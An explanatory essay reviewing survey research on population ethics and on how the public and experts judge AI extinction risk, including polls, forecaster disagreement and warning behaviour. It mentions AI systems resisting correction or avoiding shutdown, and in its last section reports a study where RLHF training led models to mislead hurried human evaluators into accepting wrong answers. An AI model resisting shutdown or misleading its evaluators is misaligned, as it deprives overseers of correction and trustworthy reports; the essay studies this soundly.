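Whether the loss of future people makes extinction worse depends on whether their existence would have been good. Suppose a population has n people with wellbeing levels w₁ to wₙ, where lives above zero are worth living. Totalists and averagists rank populations by different quantities:

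Total = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

Average = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) / n

A totalist prefers 100,000 people at +90 to 1,000 people at +100, because the total is 9 million rather than 100,000. An averagist prefers the smaller population because its average is higher.

Both views have implications that most people find hard to accept. A totalist must prefer a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living to a small, blissful one. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. An averagist must say that creating someone who suffers terribly is an improvement if the people who already exist suffer even more. For example, if ten people are at −100, adding an eleventh at −90 raises the average to about −99.1, even though it lowers the total from −1,000 to −1,090.

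Caviola and colleagues ran nine online experiments with Americans to find out which view people hold. They report 5,776 participants, but their recruitment figures add up to 4,776, of whom 4,191 remained after exclusions.

Participants cared about both total and average happiness. When everyone was equally happy, they preferred 10,000 people to 1,000. When the totals were equal, as with 4,000 people at +60 and 6,000 at +40, they clearly preferred the higher average. When the two conflicted, they preferred 100,000 people at +90 to 1,000 at +100, were roughly indifferent when the larger group was at +70, and preferred the smaller group when the larger was at +50. They did not prefer even a billion people at +50, although that group has 500,000 times as much total happiness as the smaller one.

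Only 47% of participants recognised that the 4,000 and the 6,000 had equal totals, so some may have been confused. An anonymous economist raised this concern in an evaluation, summarised by David Reinstein, for The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research. But Caviola and colleagues found the same preference among participants who answered every check correctly, so confusion does not account for it.

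In the last experiment, participants compared 1,000 people at −100 with the same 1,000 plus another 1,000 at −90. On average they slightly preferred the larger population, as an averagist would. But when Caviola and colleagues asked in general terms whether it is good to add people whose lives are bad but less bad than average, the typical answer was no. In the comparison, participants probably judged each civilisation as a whole and didn't notice that the only difference was extra suffering.

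Two of the experiments told some participants to follow their gut reaction and others to think long and hard. Those who reflected gave more totalist answers. For happy populations in the last experiment, their mean answer was 3.9, compared with 3.3 for the gut-reaction group, on a scale from 1 (fully averagist) to 7 (fully totalist). Even after reflection, then, the mean was still slightly on the averagist side. In the first of the two experiments, everyone in a population was equally happy, so participants could see the average easily but had to multiply to find the total. Caviola and colleagues accept that intuition might favour totals when those are easier to find.

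### Does suffering count three times as much as happiness?

In the first experiment, participants imagined a world of 1,000 people in which each person was either extremely happy or extremely unhappy. They said about 75% would have to be happy for the world to be better than nothing. That is three happy people for each unhappy one, which might suggest that people give suffering three times the weight of happiness.

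It does not follow that people give suffering extra moral weight. Let p be the share of happy people, h the intensity of their happiness, s the intensity of the others' suffering, and k the moral weight of a unit of suffering relative to a unit of happiness. Happiness and suffering balance when p × h = (1 − p) × k × s. With p at 75%, k × s/h equals 3. The examples were falling in love and torture, and if torture is three times as intense as falling in love, then k is 1 and suffering has no extra weight.

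The second experiment used a symmetrical scale from −100 to +100. Participants required 72% of people to be happy when both states were extreme and 65% when both were mild. The mixed cases cast more doubt on the idea of a fixed weight. When the happy people were in bliss and the others only mildly unhappy, participants still required 62% to be happy. When the happy people were mildly happy and the others in extreme misery, they required 82%. If "mild" means 10 points, the first answer implies a weight k of about 16 and the second a k below 0.5. Participants may have been following a much simpler rule, such as wanting a clear majority to be happy.

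A third experiment specified that the happiness and suffering were mild and equally intense. The average fell to about 61%, or roughly 1.5 happy people for each unhappy one. The most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants answered 50% or 51%, giving happiness and suffering almost equal weight. The Unjournal's anonymous evaluator objects to reporting such averages as what "people believe", and this result supports the objection because many participants did not hold the average view.

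Stijn Bruers, the other evaluator in Reinstein's summary, thinks even the remaining asymmetry may come from the wording. Participants said what share of happy people would make a world "overall positive", but nobody asked them what share of unhappy people would make it overall negative. Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally might require 61% happy people for the first and 61% unhappy people for the second, and regard everything in between as neutral. Asking both questions would show whether the wording explains the asymmetry.

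### Is it good to create happy people?

Participants judged that adding a very happy person makes the world better, whereas many philosophers hold that making existing people happy is good but creating more happy people is neutral. If the philosophers' view is right, the loss of future generations does not by itself make extinction worse. On a seven-point scale where 4 means no change, participants gave 5.1 to adding a very happy person to a world of a million people who are neither happy nor unhappy, and 3.1 to adding a very unhappy one. The two ratings were about equally far from 4, and a second experiment found the same symmetry for an empty world and for one with 10 billion people.

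Spears (2019), in *The Asymmetry of population ethics*, independently reached a similar result. He asked whether a future child's quality of life matters to the decision to have the child. Few respondents thought that only a bad life matters, and more reflective respondents were more likely to say that a good life matters too. Bruers still has only weak confidence in the conclusion, because he expects people's answers to depend on which populations they can choose from.

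People who value adding one happy person may not value adding trillions. Participants' preference for the larger of two happy populations weakened as the populations grew and then reversed, and they slightly preferred 1 billion people to 10 billion. The median ideal size for a happy civilisation was 1.5 million. Caviola and colleagues specified that there would be no crowding or shortage of resources, but some comments suggest that participants worried about crowding anyway.

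All of these civilisations lasted for millions of years, so the answers concern how many people live at once, not how long humanity continues. People may care more about how long it continues. *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, a conference poster by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, reports that people prefer a smaller humanity that lasts longer, such as 1 million people at a time for 300,000 years, to a larger one that ends sooner. If so, many people who want to prevent extinction want humanity to continue for its own sake, rather than to create as much happiness as possible.

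The anonymous evaluator's broadest objection is that nobody has experience of choosing between populations, so the answers may reflect social norms, or guesses within a utilitarian framework that participants could not reject. Reinstein's summary includes no reply from Caviola and colleagues, but one of their experiments partly addresses the point by letting participants answer that the question made no sense or that they did not know. Fewer than 2% did. The evaluator also accepts that the problem affects every group in an experiment equally, so it does not undermine differences between groups. The objection therefore weakens the 75% figure more than the effect of reflection.

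## How do people judge the risks of advanced AI?

Most Americans now have a view on AI. The argument that advanced AI poses an existential threat is, roughly, that developers may build systems more capable than humans before they know how to give them the right goals, and that such systems could stop anyone from correcting them. Section 9.2 of the Global Priorities Institute agenda asks what people make of this argument and whether AI researchers are more or less concerned than others. It also asks which biases could undermine efforts to align AI, meaning to make it pursue the goals people intend.

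Pollsters usually ask people about this argument's conclusion without presenting the argument. A respondent who agrees may be thinking of a film, a news story or the argument itself.

### Worry, probability, priority and policy

The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, interviewed 2,140 US adults on 24–28 September 2026. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Another 27% chose "about right" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The margin of error was 2.9 points.

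Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports almost the same share giving that answer, 63%, in a survey on 17–23 February. But only 19% thought the pace about right and 2% too slow, while 16% chose "not sure". If opinion had not changed between the two surveys, offering "not sure" mostly drew people away from the other two answers and very few from the majority.

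People who think AI is moving too fast may be worried about their jobs, their electricity bills or the future of humanity. Pew regularly asks how people feel about "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life", which doesn't distinguish between these worries. In its survey of 3,488 adults on 22–28 June 2026, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned (Pew Research Center, 2026).

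Polls that mention extinction measure at least four things: how worried people are, how likely they think extinction is, how AI ranks among other problems, and what they want done. Two American polls from 2026 cover all four. One, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), surveyed adults and was released on 30 September. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes the other, which surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June.

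| What the question measured | Answer | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| Worry | 73% are very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Probability | 27% think it likely that AI will make humanity extinct | Jain |
| Priority | 6% name AI as one of their top two issues | Jain |
| Policy | 86% would make AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development | Quinnipiac University Poll |

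The first two figures are compatible, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% can still be very concerned about such a bad outcome. Respondents have to decide for themselves whether "concerned" refers to how bad the outcome would be or how likely they think it is. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a poll in which about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk, a result between the first two.

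Voters who thought AI would probably cause human extinction were only slightly more likely than other voters to include AI in their top two issues. About 2% of all voters thought extinction likely and included AI, while a quarter thought it likely but left AI out. This means roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely included AI, compared with between 5% and 6% of other voters.

This poll doesn't establish the claim in Jain's title that these voters don't care, because it doesn't distinguish a voter who ranks AI third from one who never thinks about it. AI also competes for the top two places with the economy, healthcare and the Iran war, which led voters' priorities in October, according to *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026). Similarly, Coleman and colleagues' participants ranked extinction in general sixth of eight issues. Jain's explanation is that the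 danger stays theoretical until people see effects in their own lives, after which opinion can change quickly.

Support for regulation is broad but depends on how strict the measure is. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same preference for slowing over stopping. The 86% support for safety standards is more informative than the 91% in the same poll who call "guardrails" important, because the question about standards mentions a cost to companies. However, nobody asked respondents what they would give up themselves.

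### Is concern about AI partisan?

In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were that AI might bring about "the end of the human race on Earth". Forty-six percent chose one of the two most concerned answers. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern has since risen from 42% to 61% among liberals, while among conservatives it has gone from 45% to 44%.

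Other evidence suggests that politics has little effect on concern about AI. In a Clearer Thinking study of sixteen AI concerns, political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern, and the statistical model explained only 8% of the differences between people. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist quoted by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, calls concern about AI bipartisan.

Both descriptions can be right, because Democrats and Republicans agree more about AI policy than about how serious the risks are. Labow reports that similar shares of each party want the government to prioritise human control of AI. But in a YouGov poll on 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

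The partisan divide may also be recent. In a YouGov (2026) poll from around the end of May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. AP-NORC's figures in September were 76% and 54%. Ortutay and Sanders report that by then leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown and President Trump was resisting one. Republicans may have been following him. But the two pollsters use different samples and questions, which may account for some of the change.

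### Are AI researchers more worried than the public?

AI researchers are much more optimistic than the public about AI's everyday effects. In Pew's 2024 surveys, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the US over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of US adults.

People can expect advanced AI to go well and still be concerned about the worst outcome. Katja Grace and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

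For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts. 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Field sees this as a reason to explain the basic concepts better. But concern could also lead to familiarity, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety.

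Unfamiliarity with the arguments cannot explain why people still disagree after spending weeks on them. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together eleven people who were concerned about AI and eleven sceptics to read each other's arguments and debate for eight weeks. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of forecasting short-term questions. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues, reports that the median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% among the sceptics at the end of the project. Neither group had changed its estimate much.

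Both groups put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at around 90%, and they had similar expectations for the next few years. The most useful question they found was whether independent evaluators would conclude, before 2030, that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would have closed only about a twentieth of the gap between the groups.

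Much of the disagreement was about timescale and the burden of proof. Over a thousand years, and with a broader definition of disaster, the medians were 40% and 30%. The sceptics expected change to be slower, with more chances to correct mistakes, and wanted strong evidence before accepting that something unprecedented would happen this century. The concerned group thought that creating a more capable kind of agent was dangerous by default, so they put the burden of proof on claims of safety. Both groups made their forecasts before the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 existed. Repeating the exercise with the same people would show whether experience with these systems has narrowed the disagreement, which argument did not do.

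### How much do the numbers depend on the question?

Grace and colleagues randomly gave researchers different versions of their extinction question. In one version, researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5%. In another, they estimated the probability that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and the median was 10%.

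The two medians are inconsistent, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction (deliberate misuse is another), so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Describing a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. The difference in opinion may be smaller than the doubling suggests, because people like round numbers, and a small shift can move a median from 5 to 10.

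The public may do something similar. In one YouGov survey, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. The figures for AI alone were higher, at 61% among liberals and 44% among conservatives, even though AI is a technology. This comparison is looser than the one between researchers, since YouGov ran the polls at different times and not all Democrats are liberals.

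The way people express a probability can affect their estimate far more than the description of the event does. Karger has described an experiment in which members of the public estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. Those who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%. Others first saw examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and answered in odds. Their median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower.

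Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely may write 1% or 5% because smaller percentages don't come to mind. But the rare events may have led people to think a tiny number was expected. The experiment doesn't show which figure is closer to what people believe, or whether they had any figure in mind before the researchers asked. It does make the 5% that Coleman and colleagues found in the US hard to take literally. Comparisons between groups who answered the same question are safer.

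### Do stories about extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics of the existential risk debate accept that people are worried about human extinction, but argue that the worry does damage by drawing public attention away from biased algorithms, misinformation and lost jobs.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested critics' claim that warnings of AI catastrophe draw attention away from present harms. In three experiments with 10,800 participants, they randomly assigned people to read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its present effects on society, or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophic risks without reducing concern about present harms. Participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they read.

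This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that worrying about one risk makes a person worry less about another. But participants didn't have to trade one concern off against another, just as they don't on the Moral Expansiveness Scale. Critics are often most worried about parliamentary time, research grants and front pages, which are limited. Reading a few headlines also can't reproduce the effect of years of news coverage. A follow-up could have participants, or preferably civil servants and editors, divide a fixed budget between the two kinds of risk after reading the same headlines.

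### When one decision or one warning matters

Public opinion has little direct influence on some dangerous choices, because a single company or laboratory can make them alone. Suppose ten AI developers each discover a method that would be harmful to publish. All ten want to do what is best for the world, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that publication is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is

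1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

If any one of ten developers can publish alone, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to do so, the chance of harm is 40%. Lowering that to 5% would require each developer to have an error rate of about 0.5%. If publication required a majority of the ten, the chance of a wrong decision would be about 3 in a million. These figures assume that the developers make errors independently. If all ten relied on the same misleading test, they would tend to be wrong together, and the chance of harm would be closer to 5% under either rule.

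Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. In *It Only Takes One* (2025), Joshua Lewis, Carter Allen and colleagues ran eight experiments to test whether people allow for it. Some were economic games, and others gave scenarios to professionals, including AI researchers, doctors, judges and elected policymakers. Participants often acted when their own information slightly favoured acting, without considering that others might know something they didn't. People's dislike of being solely responsible for a bad outcome partly offset this tendency, reducing the number of rash decisions when only a few people could act and knew that the stakes were high.

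Few companies can build the most advanced AI, and their leaders know the stakes, which is the more encouraging case. But everyone in these experiments shared the same goal, whereas competing companies do not, and the fear that a rival will go first gives each company another reason to act.

People may stay silent about a risk when they should warn others. *Crying Wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2025) reports ten studies on natural, technological and financial risks, with 5,342 participants, including AI researchers and members of the public in the US and China. Participants were reluctant to warn about unlikely disasters because they expected others to call them alarmist and blame them for wasted resources if nothing happened. They were more reluctant when they would be the only one giving the warning, or when the risk was speculative. Extinction from AI was a speculative risk for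 a long time, so researchers' early silence may have been poor evidence that they weren't worried.

A false alarm should damage an expert's credibility much less than people fear. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a disaster within ten years at 5%, another puts it at 0.5%, and nothing happens. The first expert gave this outcome a 95% chance and the second gave it 99.5%, so a listener who had trusted them equally should now favour the second by only about 51 to 49. It would take something like a hundred comparable warnings to tell whose estimates were better, because the first expert would then expect about five disasters and the second would probably expect none.

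Nobody can build such a record for human extinction. Experts can instead forecast smaller events that would come first, but the concerned and sceptical forecasters found few such events on which they disagreed. *Crying Wolf* suggests letting experts warn anonymously to protect their reputations. Anonymity would also hide their track records, so an organisation that checks credentials and publishes only the combined estimates might work better than full anonymity.

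### Human judgement as part of the machine

Developers also depend on human judgement to build AI. They often train a model by having people compare its answers, then rewarding it for producing the kind those people prefer. The model therefore learns any consistent error in their judgements. GPI's agenda suggests one such error, the curse of knowledge, in which people struggle to imagine not knowing what they know. A designer who knows what she meant by an instruction may overestimate how easily an AI system can work it out.

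The agenda's reading list on AI includes *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then both at the AI company OpenAI. They argue that safety methods that rely on people's answers need to be tested on people, and that machine learning researchers are not trained to do this. Their main example is debate, where two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judges which is right. They hope the judge can recognise the better case even without being able to solve the problem alone, because it is easier to expose a lie than to defend one.

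Psychologists can test whether that is true of human judges, and Irving and Askell point out that they needn't wait for better AI. Two human experts can debate in front of a judge who doesn't know their field, with one expert assigned the wrong answer. Researchers can then measure how often the judge is right, which people judge best, whether training helps, and whether skill in one subject carries over to another. Frequent mistakes would suggest that the method won't work, though good results with human debaters wouldn't show that people can judge a machine that argues better than any human.

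Later work gives reason to take the concern seriously. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Jiaxin Wen, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues (2025) had people judge a model's answers before and after it was trained on human preferences. Evaluators had three to ten minutes for each task, which was either a question about a long text or a programming problem. After training, the model was no better at the tasks, but people were more likely to think it was right. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programming problems.

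The models earned rewards for answers that seemed correct to people in a hurry, and learned to produce them, though no one had instructed them to deceive. The models were small by current standards and the evaluators had little time, so the exact figures may not apply to current systems or to careful experts. More time and better tools might reduce evaluators' errors. Evaluators' confidence would be a poor guide to whether an answer is correct, since training the models this way had made evaluators more confident in wrong answers.
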